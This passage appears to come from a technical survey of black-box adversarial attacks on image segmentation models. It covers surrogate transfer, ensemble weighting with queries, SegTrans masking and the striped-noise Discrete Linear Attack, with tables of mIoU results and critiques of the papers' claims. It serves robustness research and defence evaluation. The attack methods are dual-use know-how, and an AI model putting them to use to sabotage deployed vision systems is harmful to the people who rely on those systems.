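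The table gives the victim's mIoU on Cityscapes. The surrogate with the small MobileNet backbone has 2.2 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for the ResNet-50 model and 42.5 million for the ResNet-101 model.

| Surrogate | Victim | PGD | Momentum only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 29.90% | 13.98% | 8.92% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 20.64% | 11.02% | 11.51% |
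| DeepLabV3+, MobileNet | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 47.43% | 29.76% | 12.85% |
| DeepLabV3+, MobileNet | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 54.50% | 34.58% | 20.01% |

He and colleagues suggest attacking a small surrogate when the victim model is too large to compute gradients through. The small surrogate gives the weakest attack with every method, as the last two rows show, but the combined techniques recover much of the lost strength.

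Some of the gain from momentum comes from using more of the budget. PGD's perturbations have a root mean square change of 2.6 colour steps (a PSNR of about 40 dB), while those of the momentum attack have 5.8 steps (about 33 dB). Single-step FGSM, which changes almost every value by the full 8 steps, shows the same effect. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, FGSM left the MobileNet model at 28.3% and PGD left it at 39.9%, although PGD did far more damage to the surrogate. Two attacks with the same l-infinity budget can therefore differ in transfer just because one makes larger changes.

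### Several surrogates and a few queries

An attacker can also optimise one perturbation against several surrogates, so that it can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) do this by running PGD on a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. They test the result with one query to the victim model, then raise or lower one surrogate's weight, recompute the perturbation and test again with another query. They keep whichever weight degrades the victim model's predictions most.

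In their targeted test on Cityscapes, the attack tries to make the model label the largest region of the image, usually road or building, as an unlikely class. The table gives the share of that region's pixels that changed to the target class, at a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.21% | 7.58% |
| 5 | 0 | 23.88% | 16.08% |
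| 5 | 20 | 69.09% | 69.65% |

More surrogates help somewhat, but most of the gain comes from the 20 queries. For untargeted attacks, six surrogates reduced the PSPNet victim's mIoU to 4.91% without queries and 1.55% with 20. Cai and colleagues compare this with 24.18% for a single surrogate, but their single-surrogate scores are identical to those Gu and colleagues had published for less accurate models. They appear to have copied the scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding surrogates.

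The attack needs few queries but a lot of computation. If each PGD run takes ten updates, 20 queries with six surrogates require 1,200 forward-backward passes per image, more than most white-box attacks use.

### SegTrans

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, try to improve transfer from a single surrogate. They argue that context helps the victim model withstand an attack. If the attack disturbs the person on a motorcycle, for example, the model can still recognise the person from the motorcycle. They also found that different models respond to different parts of the same image, so a perturbation fitted to one model's response to the whole image may not work on another model.

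SegTrans therefore hides most of the image from the surrogate. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random square of 32 by 32 pixels in each, and blacks out the rest, which leaves about 6% of the pixels in a 512 by 512 image. For every update, it makes five such versions and uses their gradients to change the perturbation. The surrogate has little context left, so the perturbation has to work on local detail.

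Song and colleagues tested four architectures (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+), each with MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, as both surrogates and victims. They define the attack success rate as the number of mIoU points the victim loses. The table converts this to the remaining mIoU for two pairs of models, at 8/255 and with ten updates by default. It includes *TranSegPGD* (2023), a two-stage variant of SegPGD designed for transfer, and MI-FGSM, a momentum attack from image classification. The last two columns are for Cityscapes.

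| Attack | Pascal VOC, FCN to PSPNet | Cityscapes, PSPNet to DeepLabV3+ | Root mean square change | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.5% | 64.1% | – | – |
| PGD | 47.8% | 25.6% | 3.2 steps | 2.86 |
| TranSegPGD | 44.9% | 20.1% | 3.2 steps | 2.61 |
| Dynamic scaling | 36.6% | 18.2% | 3.2 steps | 3.04 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.5% | 15.8% | 6.3 steps | 2.80 |
| Cai and colleagues | 32.8% | 12.6% | 3.2 steps | 1.05 |
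| SegTrans | 28.4% | 9.7% | 7.6 steps | 2.19 |

SegTrans does the most damage in both cases, but it also makes by far the largest changes, close to the maximum of 8 steps at every colour value. Cai and colleagues' attack comes within 3 to 5 points of SegTrans with less than half the change. Comparing the attacks at the same root mean square change would show how much the masking itself contributes.

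Dynamic scaling is also at a disadvantage if it ran for ten updates like the other attacks, since Gu and colleagues designed it for about 1,000. With that many updates, and a ResNet-50 PSPNet as the surrogate, they reduced the score of a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-101 backbone from 62.8% to 9.0% on Cityscapes. SegTrans achieves about the same result on a similar pair of models, but dynamic scaling takes many times the computation.

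Song and colleagues write that SegTrans is at most 6% slower than PGD, but in their measurements it is 23% slower on Cityscapes and 18% slower on Pascal VOC. Even these slowdowns are surprisingly small for a method that computes gradients for five masked images per update, perhaps because the times include a lot of work besides the attack.

They also write that the choice of surrogate has little effect, but their results contradict this. On Pascal VOC, attacks computed on an FCN surrogate with ResNet-50 reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone to 13.0%, while attacks computed on a surrogate with MobileNet reduced it only to 40.6%.

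### Attacks that see only the output

In a query-based attack, the attacker sends images to the victim model and uses its responses to improve the perturbation, so no surrogate is needed. In the hardest version, called decision-based, the victim model returns only the predicted class of each pixel, without probabilities.

Without gradients, the attacker has to find out by trial which changes help. Estimating a single gradient by testing each colour value of a full Cityscapes image separately would take 6.3 million queries, or more than a week at ten queries per second. Practical attacks change many values at once, but each query then gives only one score for millions of changes combined. According to Cai and colleagues, conventional query-based attacks take hundreds or thousands of queries.

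*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual black-box attack on classifiers fails on segmentation models. That attack starts with a heavily distorted image that the classifier gets wrong, then shrinks the distortion for as long as the answer stays wrong. In segmentation, shrinking the distortion makes some pixels correct again at almost every step, so the attacker has no single event to use as a stopping point. Successive changes also interfere with each other, so a pixel flipped by one change can flip back with the next.

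Their Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) uses the mIoU of the attacked image as its score and narrows the search in two ways. Every colour value changes by exactly +ε or −ε, and all values in a row or column get the same sign. For a full-size image this leaves 1,024 or 2,048 signs to choose instead of 6.3 million. With 50 queries, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. It tries ten random patterns of stripes, alternating between horizontal and vertical, and keeps the one with the lowest mIoU.
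2. It flips all the signs, then those in each half of the image, each quarter and so on, and keeps every flip that lowers the mIoU. The remaining 40 queries are enough to get through the sixteenths and start on the next level.

The table gives mIoU at 8/255 after 50 queries, then after 200. Square Attack, Bandits and SignHunter are query-based attacks from image classification.

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes | PSPNet, ADE20K | SegFormer, ADE20K |
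|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.83% | 80.43% | 37.68% | 43.74% |
| Square Attack | 48.47%, 49.18% | 56.71%, 52.18% | 26.87%, 25.89% | 35.43%, 34.76% |
| SignHunter | 33.52%, 26.04% | 41.38%, 34.18% | 24.21%, 20.16% | 32.56%, 28.22% |
| Bandits | 20.81%, 17.55% | 39.43%, 36.14% | 25.02%, 23.93% | 36.32%, 35.03% |
| DLA | 2.14%, 2.06% | 18.12%, 17.78% | 10.19%, 9.85% | 28.91%, 27.85% |

DLA needs few queries more because of its striped noise than because of its search method. Going from 50 to 200 queries hardly changes its scores, and ten queries were enough to bring SegFormer down to 18.89% on Cityscapes. Replacing the sign flips with random updates changed the scores by less than one point. Ordinary segmentation models seem to be so sensitive to striped noise that trying a few random patterns is enough to find a damaging one. An attacker might need a long search against a model that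 resists stripes.

A query needs only a forward pass, so 200 queries take less computing time and memory than a white-box attack with 200 updates. The obstacle for a real attacker is that the target model's operator may notice or limit repeated queries with nearly identical images.

### What black-box attacks show about a defence

Transfer and query-based attacks don't use the defended model's gradients, so they can reveal gradient masking. If a black-box attack lowers a model's score more than a white-box attack with the same budget, masking is a likely cause.

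The defence that rounds every colour value to a multiple of 16 would stop PGD but probably not DLA. At 8/255, DLA shifts every value by 8, which moves about half of them to the next multiple, so the network receives stripes in which those values have changed by 16. The scores after a few queries would show that the defence doesn't work, and a perturbation computed on an undefended copy of the network could show it too.

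DLA could serve as the black-box attack that SEA lacks, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on ordinary models, so their results don't show whether it can find weaknesses in robust ones.

Surviving a black-box attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a white-box attack. Gu and colleagues transferred perturbations to an adversarially trained PSPNet, and its mIoU fell only from 73.46% to between 64% and 68%, but the attack never used the defended model's own gradients. Croce and colleagues did far more damage to their robust Segmenter by attacking it directly than by transferring perturbations.

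A black-box result also depends heavily on the attack. Song and colleagues report that SegTrans lowered the mIoU of adversarially trained DeepLabV3+ models to below 40%, a much larger drop than Gu and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models and training. New attacks such as *FSPGD* (2025) keep appearing, and a model that withstood the older ones would have to be tested again.

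Black-box attacks, unlike white-box attacks, measure how much protection a model gets from secrecy. If perturbations computed on a public model greatly reduce a private model's accuracy, hiding the private model's weights offers little protection. Universal perturbations also let a developer test updates with little computation, by adding a stored pattern to the validation images and running each new version of the model on them once. A large drop in accuracy would show that the new version still has the old weakness.
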